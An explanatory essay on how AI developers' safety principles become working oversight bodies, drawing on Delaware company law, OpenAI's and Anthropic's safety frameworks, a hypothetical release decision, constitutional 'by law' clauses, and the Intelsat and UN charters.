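# How broad safety principles for AI developers are turned into working oversight

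## What a safety principle leaves undecided

Oversight of AI developers means having people other than the builders of an AI system examine, approve or stop what the builders do. It usually begins with a statement of principle. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published broad commitments to safety, and governments have written similar aims into law. The committees, trusts or agencies that carry out the oversight, each with its own procedures and powers, tend to come later. How well a principle works in practice depends largely on how people design these institutions.

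Take the sentence "safety comes before profit when the two conflict". It has a close relative in force. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records a provision in the company's founding document under which its directors, on safety and security issues, may consider only the company's mission and never the financial interests of stockholders. Yet neither sentence settles whether a particular model may go on sale next Thursday. Somebody has to classify the sale as a safety issue and somebody has to weigh the test results, and the sale may go ahead while they are still arguing. Five questions stand between the principle and an answer:

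1. Which decisions does it cover?
2. Who decides?
3. What information do they receive?
4. What happens if nobody acts?
5. Who may change the arrangement?

This list is meant for comparing cases, and no court or regulator applies it. Others divide the subject differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, scores developers' policies on whether they name an owner for each risk, have a management-level risk committee and set a protocol for go/no-go decisions. One developer scored 90% for its committee and 75% for its protocol, but zero for risk owners because its policy mentioned none. A company can evidently set up a decision-making body without saying who is responsible for a given risk.

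### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad statement of what a developer must aim at or avoid, without a word on who applies it or how | "Safety comes before profit when the two conflict" |
| Charter | A founding text whose authors state principles and intend them to bind those who later run the organisation | OpenAI's text of 2018 ("the Charter", with a capital, always means this one) |
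| Specification | The later step that fixes how people apply a principle, by naming a body, a procedure, a threshold or a power | A board resolves that no model goes on sale until three named directors approve |
| Deferral | Leaving a question open in the founding text for someone to decide later | The founders write "appropriate oversight" and stop there |
| Delegation | A deferral that names who is to decide | "The board shall define appropriate oversight" |
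| Default | What happens if nobody ever takes the later decision | Releases go ahead as before |
| Oversight body | A board, committee, trust or agency whose task is to check decisions that others make | A safety committee of directors |
| Review procedure | The fixed steps by which people examine a decision before or after someone takes it | Test report on Monday, committee vote by Friday, written reasons |
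| Separation of powers | Giving the making of rules, the taking of decisions and the checking of them to different people, none of whom controls the others | The board writes release rules, the chief executive applies them, and auditors whom neither can dismiss check the results |
| Entrenchment | Making a provision harder to change than ordinary decisions are | Amending the safety clause takes six votes of seven, other business four |

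OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities of its models to safeguards and to a procedure for making decisions. When OpenAI published it, the company had not yet worked out the safeguards for models at the highest danger level, which it calls Critical, and it wrote that further development would halt until it had. Leaving the safeguards undecided therefore holds up the company's development, which would not happen under a policy with the same gap but no such clause.

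### The company law behind a release

A frontier developer, one that trains the most capable models, is usually a company, so the first rules on who decides come from company law. OpenAI's business, for example, is a Delaware corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the corporation or directs those who do. Unless the company's documents set other numbers, a majority of the directors must attend for a meeting to be valid (the quorum), and a majority of those present decides. The board may give most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, but not the power to change the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules.

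The certificate of incorporation is the document that founds the company. Lawyers often call it the company's charter, but the table uses that word in a different sense. The certificate can replace many of Delaware's rules. It can give the board's powers to other people, and it can create classes of stock with different rights, so that one class elects certain directors and another has no say in choosing them. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason, but if one class elects a director, only the holders of that class can do so. A safety committee's independence therefore depends partly on who owns which shares.

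Directors owe fiduciary duties, meaning they must act carefully and put the interests they serve ahead of their own. In an ordinary business corporation, those interests are mainly financial. A public benefit corporation is also for-profit, but its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware first authorised the form in 2013. The law firm Weil reports that nearly two dozen such companies now trade on public markets or plan to, and that there are still few court rulings on their directors' duties.

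On 29 July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected a challenge to a deal approved by the board of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. The deal would convert debt into shares and raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders had sued, arguing that the directors had passed over more valuable alternatives. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximise stockholder value even when control changes hands.

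Directors of a public benefit corporation may therefore accept lower revenue for the sake of safety, but the law does little to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director meets the duty to balance competing interests with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so poor that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue over this duty, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need a $2 billion stake. Members of the public whom a model might harm have no claim under these provisions.

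Requiring directors to balance safety against other interests is also weaker than requiring them to put safety first. A company that wants the stronger rule has to write it into its certificate of incorporation, as OpenAI did with a provision that allows its directors only one consideration on safety issues.

Control by a nonprofit is another way to hold a company to a mission. A nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose. It can govern a business by holding a special class of stock. OpenAI's nonprofit holds stock that the memorandum with the California Attorney General calls Class N. As long as it holds this stock, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, can remove them, and must agree in writing before the company changes its mission; a committee of the same board can halt releases. The board may also decide to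 give up the stock.

### From training run to release

A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text and code until it is good at predicting what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. Staff test intermediate versions, and the company often uses a good one internally before any customer has access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, divides this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a check could be placed at any of these three stages.

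The best-documented checks concern the release of models to customers. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the results of automated tests go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections, and the group recommends release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leadership.

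Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the board a less direct role in the decision. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other developers create anyway.

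The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Making a policy easy to amend can add checks as well as remove them. For example, one of the five versions allowed the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the log of changes in Anthropic (2026).

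*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers have become more open about external releases, but the factors behind their decisions to deploy systems internally remain unclear. Some researchers it cites suspect that these decisions are largely ungoverned. This matters because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, so a check made only at the point of sale comes after that use has begun.

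OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a check during training from early August. After testing an unreleased model, Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. By 18 August it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest planned run on hold and begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These details come from OpenAI itself.

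In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful about safety cases because engineers developed them for mature technologies and they cannot exclude risks that nobody has thought of. A safety case may therefore reassure people more than it should.

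### A release due in ten days

Larkfield is a hypothetical Delaware corporation with seven directors, three of whom form its safety committee. Its certificate contains the sentence about safety and profit. A model is due for release on day 10. On day 0, testers report that it succeeded in 9 of 40 simulated break-ins to computer networks. The company's limit is 4. Engineers expect to repair the safeguards by day 21 but cannot promise it. Each day of delay costs $3 million, so waiting until day 21 would cost $33 million, and nobody disputes that safety and profit conflict in this case.

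Two of the committee's three members want to wait and one wants to release. Of the other four directors, three would release and one would wait, so the full board leans towards release by four to three.

Suppose first that no model can be released to customers without the committee's approval by majority vote, that the committee receives the testers' full report immediately, and that only a separate nonprofit can change these terms. The committee meets on day 3, and the motion to approve fails, one vote to two. The release halts until the committee votes to approve it.

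If coverage is limited to "new models", the product team can register the release as an update to a model already on sale. The committee then has nothing to vote on, and the model ships on day 10. OpenAI's framework partly guards against this by covering updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability and leaving doubtful cases to the advisory group. Coverage can also be too narrow if it leaves out internal use. If 400 Larkfield engineers have been using the model for six weeks, a committee with authority only over releases to customers cannot stop them.

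If the coverage is restored and the full board decides with all seven members present, approval passes four to three and the model ships on time. But the quorum is four, so if three supporters of release are travelling, approval fails by one vote to three and the release halts. If the committee only advises and the chief executive decides, a chief executive who wants a partial repair might ship on day 17, a delay that costs $21 million.

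A committee with a veto may fail to use it if it lacks key facts. Suppose the committee must still approve the release but sees only a one-page note from management. The note correctly states that the model failed at 31 of 40 break-ins, but it omits the limit. All three members approve, and the model ships on day 10. They don't see the full figures until a quarterly summary on day 30. They have little legal reason to ask for more information, because the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers.

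To see the effect of the default, suppose the committee again has its full report, but one of the two cautious members is in hospital. The two remaining members make a quorum, but they split one to one, so no motion passes. They can't decide by written consent either, which requires every member's agreement. If a release needs approval, this one stops, even though no majority voted to stop it. If a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, the model ships on day 10. If silence counts as approval 14 days after the report arrives, the model ships on day 14, at a cost of $12 million.

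In the last variation, all three members attend and refuse approval on day 3, as at the start, but the committee's powers come from an ordinary board resolution. On day 5 the board votes four to three to transfer release decisions to the chief executive, and the model ships on day 10. The outcome changes if the committee's powers are written into the certificate and the nonprofit must give a regulator 21 days' notice before consenting to a change. OpenAI's nonprofit accepted the same notice period for changes to its company's mission. If the nonprofit gives notice on day 5, the earliest date for a change is day 26, five days after the engineers expect to finish the repair.

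## What national constitutions leave to later law

A national constitution sets up the main institutions of a state and limits what they may do. Its drafters rarely settle everything. They may promise a court without saying how to choose its judges, or guarantee the vote without saying who qualifies, and expect a later parliament to decide. Some parliaments have done so within months, while others never have. Without the new legislation, countries had to rely on their older courts and laws.

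### Vague wording and "by law" clauses

*Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) describes two ways drafters postpone a decision. They can choose wording so vague that it hardly binds anyone, or write a "by law" clause, which leaves a named subject to the legislature. Burundi's 1962 constitution, for example, made citizenship depend on "rules established by law".

Vague wording leaves more room for doubt. If a constitution promises fair taxes without defining them, the drafters may have wanted a later parliament to define fairness, or they may not have thought about it. It is also unclear whether parliament or the courts should define it. In practice courts define much of this vague wording, and drafters who trust judges seem to count on that. In common law countries, where judges have long made law through their rulings, constitutions contain about 40% fewer "by law" clauses than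 otherwise similar ones elsewhere.

The clauses also differ in how much freedom they give the legislature. China's 1978 constitution gave the vote to all citizens aged 18 or over but let the legislature make exceptions of any kind. Haiti's stricter 1950 constitution required the legislature to pass a voting law that enfranchised women, and let women vote in municipal elections until the law passed.

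### Why drafters put decisions off

Constitutional drafters want to shape their country's future but can rarely supervise later legislators, so it is puzzling that they leave decisions to them. Ginsburg and Dixon argue that drafters defer to limit both the difficulty of reaching a decision now and the harm from getting it wrong. They doubt that laziness explains the choice.

Decision costs are the time and political effort that an agreement takes. Negotiators hide what they would accept, hold out for more, and bring up old grievances, often under a deadline. In East Timor, the United Nations allowed 90 days for drafting. It's easier to agree that a constitution should deal with a subject than to agree on what it should say. Kenya's drafters tried to settle a divisive question, abortion, in the 2010 constitution. Their first draft, like the previous constitution, didn't mention it. Members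 of parliament then inserted a strict ban, the expert committee loosened it, and churches campaigned against the whole constitution. It passed with 67% of the vote, though many observers had feared for months that it would fail.

Error costs arise when a provision turns out differently from what its drafters expected. In Taiwan in the 1990s, the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. In 2000 it won the presidency and had to govern under those limits. A later legislature knows more, and it can usually correct its own law by a simple majority, whereas amending a constitution tends to take more votes. South Africa's 1996 constitution told the state to widen access to land but left the method to legislation. The government could therefore change its land grants, which had favoured poor individuals,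 to give more help to larger groups and black farming entrepreneurs. Many supporters of land reform disliked the change, so not everyone would call it a correction.

High stakes can lead drafters to settle an issue or to defer it. They may spend their time on the biggest dispute and leave the smaller ones for later, as Australia's drafters did in the 1890s. After compromising on the Senate's power over money bills, they left state tariffs and the sharing of surplus revenue largely to future legislators rather than endanger the agreement. If the biggest dispute has no solution, drafters may defer that too.

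### How common the clauses are

The figures come from the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions since 1789 whose researchers ask 667 questions about each text. For 120 of these questions, they record whether the drafters explicitly left the issue to ordinary law. Of the 981 constitutions for which Ginsburg and Dixon had data, 577 (59%) left at least one of these issues to later law. The average was 2.29 issues across all the constitutions and 3.88 among those that left at least one. El Salvador's drafters of 1944 left the most, at 18.

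Constitutions have come to leave more issues to later law. Those from before 1919 deferred 1.56 issues on average, those from between the wars 2.21, and those since the Second World War 3.50. The issue they most often defer is who qualifies as a citizen, which 144 constitutions left to law. Provisions that depend on a number, such as a salary or a judge's retirement age, are also often deferred, because inflation and longer lives will almost certainly make any fixed figure wrong.

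These counts understate how much drafters leave undone, because they cover only 120 topics and give each the same weight. One scholar calculated that Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws and 56 complementary legislative acts to take full effect.

Ginsburg and Dixon also tested whether deferral helps constitutions last. After they adjusted for factors including a country's wealth, ethnic divisions and level of democracy, each additional "by law" clause was associated with about a 5% lower risk of the constitution ending. By that estimate, a constitution with four such clauses would face roughly a fifth less risk than a similar one with none. They found no clear effect from vague wording. The result for "by law" clauses is a correlation, and the model omits shocks that might bring a constitution down. It also treats every extra clause as having the same proportional effect, although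 Ginsburg and Dixon suspect that very heavy deferral shortens a constitution's life.

### Rules, standards and changing facts

A later legislature still has to choose how precise its law should be. Lawyers distinguish a rule, whose content is fixed before people act ("drive no faster than 100 km/h"), from a standard, whose content a court decides afterwards ("drive safely"). In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to behave and for the judges who later assess that behaviour. Because a law is written once but applied many times, a rule becomes more attractive the more often people apply it.

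Suppose a country must compensate owners when it takes their land for roads. A price schedule costs $900,000 to draft and $2,000 to apply to each taking. A standard of "fair compensation" costs $100,000 to agree on, but valuers and judges spend $10,000 applying it to each taking. The schedule costs $800,000 more to create and saves $8,000 per taking, so the two break even at 100 takings. For 40 takings, the schedule would cost $980,000 and the standard $500,000. For 300, the schedule would cost $1.5 million and the standard $3.1 million.

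In the next case, the government takes 20 plots a month, and land prices move so fast that a schedule is out of date after three months. The table shows the total cost of a year's 240 takings.

| Arrangement | Drafting | Applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One schedule that stays accurate all year | $0.90m | $0.48m | $1.38m |
| A new schedule every three months | $3.60m | $0.48m | $4.08m |
| "Fair compensation" | $0.10m | $2.40m | $2.50m |
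| One schedule, with a ministry updating the prices three times at $150,000 each | $1.35m | $0.48m | $1.83m |

Heavy use alone no longer favours the rule, because the rule must handle enough cases to recover its drafting cost before the facts change. At this pace, each new schedule needs 113 takings, or nearly six months, to recover that cost, but it lasts only three months. The government could avoid the cost of drafting a new schedule by leaving the old one in force, but then it would pay owners the wrong amounts.

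The rule becomes worthwhile again if it is easy to update. If the drafters had written the prices into the constitution, each change might need a constitutional amendment. A "by law" clause lets parliament change the prices or leave the figures to a ministry. Brazil's 1988 constitution, by contrast, fixed a maximum interest rate of 12% in its own text.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. This favours rules, but less so if the rules change every few months and people rely on an old version. He also separates precision from complexity. A precise price schedule can have three rows or three thousand, and a judge applying a vague standard such as "fair compensation" can consider one factor or twenty.

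### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument from error costs favors waiting for better information. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason not to wait too long. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can steer a technology most easily while it is young, but that they then know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, this early ignorance is typical because new technologies are still taking shape and their effects appear only as people use them widely.

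Waiting can be the worse choice even when it leads to a better decision. Suppose acting now costs 10 units and has a 50% chance of being a mistake that costs another 100. The expected total is 10 + 50 = 60. Waiting cuts the chance of a mistake to 10%, but by then people have built so much around the technology that acting costs 60, so the expected total is 60 + 10 = 70. If those acting now choose a measure whose mistakes they can repair for 30, the expected total falls to 10 + 15 = 25.

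Collingridge favoured that last approach, which he called corrigibility. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones, so that a society never depends on a single choice. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, points out that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging closely with his ideas for dealing with it.

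Constitutional provisions also become harder to change as people get used to them. In 1982, Canada's drafters included a much-disputed clause that lets legislatures override certain rights. By 2006, people had grown so used to it that a proposal to prevent its use found little support. Early review can also fail. Iraq's constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, while the factions were still as divided as they had been during drafting. Forming the committee took nearly a year, and parliament had not adopted its proposals by 2011.

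### The lower federal courts of the United States

The drafters of the US Constitution required a Supreme Court in 1787 but let Congress decide whether to create lower federal courts. Ginsburg and Dixon write that Federalists, who wanted a stronger national government, could agree with their opponents on this clause but not on how far the power of federal courts should reach. Australia's drafters later settled on a similar clause because the smaller states objected to costly new federal institutions.

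Congress acted quickly. The new government began work on 4 March 1789, and President Washington signed the Judiciary Act on 24 September. The Act created 13 district courts and three circuit courts. It also set the size of the Supreme Court at six members, which the drafters of the Constitution had left open.

The country still had courts and law while Congress debated, because state courts heard the cases and the Constitution obliged their judges to apply federal law even where state law conflicted with it. Supporters of a strong national government also held a majority in the first Congress, and the act needed only an ordinary majority in each house.

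Congress took much longer to settle the harder part of the question, which was whether the lower federal courts should have a general power to hear disputes over federal law. The act of 1789 left many of these disputes to the state courts, and Congress gave the lower federal courts a lasting general power to hear them only in 1875. That was 88 years after the drafters agreed on the clause that let Congress decide whether to create those courts.

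### Italy's Constitutional Court

Italy's constitution came into force on 1 January 1948. It provided for a Constitutional Court that could annul laws, but the Court did not hold its first hearing until 23 April 1956.

A law of 1948 established who could bring a case, but Parliament did not pass the two further laws that completed the rules until 1953, according to the Italian Constitutional Court (2013). Before the Court could open, Parliament then had to elect five of the 15 judges by a three-fifths majority of both houses sitting together. After the elections of 1953, the parties struggled to agree on names, and the bench was not complete until 1955. The high majority was meant to keep any one party from choosing the judges alone, but it also let a minority keep the Court closed.

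Disagreement about the Court itself contributed to the delay. According to the Italian Constitutional Court, several of the constitution's drafters had worried about letting a small panel of judges annul laws Parliament had passed. The drafters still agreed in principle to a court, but the doubts returned when people had to make it work.

A transitional provision in Italy's constitution kept the earlier rules in force for constitutional disputes until the new Constitutional Court began work. The Court of Cassation, the country's highest ordinary court, therefore handled these disputes for eight years, according to TheCourt.ca's *Report from Italy*. Its judges treated many constitutional guarantees as unenforceable until Parliament passed laws to carry them out. As a result, many provisions remained uninterpreted and old Fascist laws still burdened the courts, according to *ITALY*, a Time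 report from the period.

In its first judgment, in June 1956, Italy's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a 1931 police law that required people to get permission to hand out leaflets or put up posters. Those provisions had stayed in force for eight years under a constitution that guaranteed free expression. The delay also left two high courts with different approaches to existing law. *Legality vs Constitutional Principles* (Storti, 2017) describes a clash between the Court of Cassation, which defended the authority of that law, and the Constitutional Court, which tested it against the constitution.

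The interim had been easier in the United States because state judges already had to apply the new Constitution, while Italian judges largely went on applying the old laws. Italy also needed more decisions, one of them by a three-fifths majority, so the work could stop at more points.

### When the later law never comes

Some legislatures never make the decision left to them. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed new political parties, but the law needed to create them never took effect. Ginsburg and Dixon think this deepened the deadlock in parliament and helped make the 1973 coup possible. In Iraq, drafters working to a tight American timetable left the electoral system and much of how oil revenue would be shared to legislation. Parliament did not pass a basic election law until 2009 and had still not passed a national oil law in 2011. By then, the Kurdish region had claimed the authority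 to make its own oil law.

In Brazil, the number of laws left to pass and the weakness of the legislature made each other worse. Congress drafted the 1988 constitution itself, with several hundred members and dozens of subcommittees, and left hundreds of laws for later. The electoral system then produced a Congress of many small parties. Even the largest held only 15% of the seats in the lower house when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. Congress never passed many of these laws, and the executive, the courts and the states settled matters that the drafters had meant for Congress.

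These failures suggest limits on what drafters should leave to the legislature. A legislature can't decide when to meet for the first time or how many votes it needs at that meeting, so drafters must settle these matters in advance. They also shouldn't leave it more contested questions than it can handle. For high-stakes questions, Ginsburg and Dixon recommend a default that applies until the legislature acts.

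Australia's constitution, for instance, contained temporary rules on who could vote in federal elections and how. In 1902, a year after the federation began, Parliament replaced the rules on who could vote, but it did not replace those on procedure until 1918. Elections went ahead throughout, so the 17-year delay did no practical harm. Italy's example shows that the content of a default also matters, because the one its drafters chose kept in force the laws that the new Court was supposed to examine.

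### Leaving the question to those it binds

The main objection to deferral is that it may let people write the rules meant to restrain them. Ginsburg and Dixon provide some evidence of this. Of the 577 constitutions that deferred anything, 126 let legislators set the qualifications for their own office, 100 let them set their own pay, 54 let them decide which outside jobs they could hold, and 46 let them choose the system by which voters elect them. Italy's Parliament similarly had to help set up a court that could annul its laws.

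The problem extends beyond constitutions. Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, observes that rules meant to correct the failings of courts, agencies and states typically require further decisions about their details. If the same institution makes those decisions, its failings can reappear in the details. Even an independent regulator may be open to influence, as Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) show with an economic model in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. A regulator that waits to set a requirement can learn from firms' behaviour what it costs them to comply. But a firm that is large relative to its market will then try to influence the requirement, for instance by taking few precautions so that precautions look expensive. The firm gains nothing from such tactics if the regulator fixes the rule in advance.

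One reply is that founders have interests too. Southern delegates to the American convention of 1787 obtained 20 years' protection for the slave trade from Congress. In Brazil, legislators wrote the constitution, so much the same people would have made the decision if it had been made earlier. This reply is weaker where the drafters are more independent than those who follow them. Thailand once barred members of a drafting assembly from standing for parliament for two years after their work ended, so that they would not design offices they might soon hold.

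Drafters can also narrow what they delegate. Ginsburg and Dixon examined 81 clauses on voting qualifications and found that 58 required the legislature to act, while 64 limited what it could decide. A limit on content can hold if courts enforce it, but an order to legislate is harder to enforce. India's constitution requires the state to try to secure a uniform civil code, a single set of family and property laws for people of every religion. In the 1990s, petitioners asked the Supreme Court to compel the government to act, but the court dismissed the case and left the matter to the legislature.

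A better safeguard is a default that legislators would rather not live with. Suppose a constitution leaves the rules on their outside jobs to later law. If they may hold any job until that law passes, they benefit from delaying it. If they may hold none, they have to propose exceptions in public and vote for them. Legislators make the decision in both cases, but under the second default they give up outside work for as long as they delay.

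Courts can create similar pressure by controlling when their rulings take effect. *Living to Fight Another Day* (Dixon and Issacharoff, 2016) examines courts that rule against a government but postpone the practical effect. A court may declare a law invalid yet leave it in force for a year so that parliament can replace it. If parliament does nothing, the law lapses. Courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia have used forms of postponement. It can help a young court avoid a direct confrontation before it has the authority to win one. However, the method works only under certain conditions, and sometimes it only delays a conflict that was bound to come.

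## Two international charters that postponed their institutions

Governments that found an international organisation can also put off hard decisions, but no parliament above them can take those decisions later. The same governments must negotiate again, and the strongest can often refuse. The 1964 agreement that created Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications system, committed its members to a second round of talks, and they held it. The United Nations Charter of 1945, by contrast, left the supply of armed forces to later agreements that its members never made, and provided for a review conference that has never taken place.

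### A quick agreement on American terms

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States led in communications satellites. In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to a global system. He wanted a quick victory in the space race, and his officials hoped to win influence in developing countries. They also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to build the system with other nations.

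This history comes from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

The US left the UN and the developing countries out of the first talks because it expected them to demand one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would use UN talks to cause delay. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, and the US insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

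European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted interim terms that favoured the US in return for a promise of new negotiations. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better bargain later. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for an exploratory meeting in Rome in February 1964, already listed interim and definitive arrangements as separate subjects.

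### Votes under the interim agreement

Each member's quota set both its votes and its share of the costs. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The US began with about 60% of the votes. Later members could receive no more than 17% between them, so the US share could never fall below 50.5%, by Forethought's calculation.

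The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required the governing committee to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary business, so the US could win any such vote alone. But it could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required members with at least 8.5 votes in addition to those of the largest member.

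Proposals on fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The US held 60 votes, so the threshold was 72.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so at least four more had to come from Europe.

If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for decisions on the first satellites and on the budgets, contracts and launches they needed. The three non-European allies could then supply the missing votes by themselves. European members could delay such a decision by two months but not block it, and the US still needed votes from some of its allies. In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously.

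The treaty did little to separate powers. COMSAT managed the system and also held the American quota, so the manager cast the largest vote in the committee that supervised it. The other members had some protection, because contracts above $500,000 and COMSAT's pay as manager were among the 14 matters.

### The second negotiation

Article IX of the agreement set a timetable for the promised talks. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and its report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The US government then had three months to convene a conference. The parties were to aim to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. The article also required the new arrangements to open membership to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments, and give all parties a chance to influence general policy.

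The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened on 24 February 1969, both on time, but agreement took longer. A preparatory committee met three times that year to reduce the number of competing proposals. At a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The final conference opened in April 1971 and agreed on a text in May. By December 1972 two-thirds of the members had signed. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) entered into force on 12 February 1973, just over three years after the target date.

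| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | About 60% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much the US used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Governing bodies | One committee, with votes by quota | An assembly with one vote per country, a meeting of investors, and a board of governors for daily management |
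| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The founding governments had wanted a single global system that all nations could use and help run. The second agreement gave most members a larger part in running it. It kept the old language about a single system but weakened the commitment to one.

### Why the US kept its promise

The US had reason to stall because Article XV kept the interim terms, which gave it a majority, in force until new ones replaced them. American negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Abbott Washburn, who took part in the later talks, recalled in an oral history from COMSAT History that Intelsat had some 69 members by then and that they wanted an international organisation instead of one dominated by the US. The central issue was how far the US would agree to this, and Washburn thought it helped explain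 why the talks took so long.

If the conference had not met by the spring of 1969, the timetable would have made it clear to everyone which government had failed to call it. Preparation began well before then. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* contains an American paper dated 3 October 1967 on the definitive arrangements, written 15 months before the committee's report was due.

By then the US also had less to lose, because the decision it had cared most about, the choice of satellite, had already been made. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed many spacecraft and expensive ground stations. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and suited poorer countries better. It used its early influence to get them, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. Forethought concludes that the US willingly traded long-term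 influence for speed and short-term control.

The other members also had leverage, because calls need a ground station at each end and any government could leave the agreement on three months' notice. Walkouts would also have spoiled the display of cooperation that the US had wanted from the start. The US had influence beyond its votes, since only it could launch satellites for its allies. European governments asked for assurances that it would launch theirs. According to a US State Department record of those discussions, the US would not commit in advance to launching a satellite if Intelsat had made a finding against it.

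### The UN's missing army and missing review

The United Nations Charter gave the Security Council the power to use force against aggressors. Article 43 committed all members to provide troops, but only under special agreements to be negotiated later. These agreements were to fix the number and type of forces, how ready they should be and where they should be stationed. The Council was to start negotiating "as soon as possible", but the Charter set no date.

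A Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members (the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France), worked on the terms. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equal forces, while the others preferred contributions that differed in kind but were comparable overall. Cold War tensions left the committee effectively defunct by 1948, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. No state has concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Council instead authorises willing states to use force, and the UN asks members to volunteer troops for peacekeeping.

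The review conference began, like Intelsat's second negotiation, as a concession to the weaker side. Many smaller states disliked the veto, which lets any permanent member block the Council's decisions on matters of substance. Article 109 gave them a chance to reopen the subject. If no review conference had met within ten years, a proposal to call one would automatically go on the General Assembly's agenda, and a simple majority there, with any seven members of the Council, could approve it. In 1955 the Assembly voted that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to consider when, but no conference has been held.

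No permanent member can veto the calling of a conference, but each can prevent any amendment from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, so a conference may leave the Charter unchanged. The Global Governance Forum's *Reinventing the United Nations* acknowledges that this lets some states block fundamental reform, but argues that pessimists underestimate the Charter's flexibility and the changes in states' interests. Jérôme Bellion-Jourdan, a diplomat and negotiator, suggests in the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that a better-designed negotiation could open a realistic path to a conference. Governments have amended the Charter on narrower points, for example to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15.

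| | Intelsat's second agreement | UN forces (Article 43) | UN review (Article 109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Dates for the report, the conference and entry into force | "As soon as possible" | A date for discussing a conference, none for holding one |
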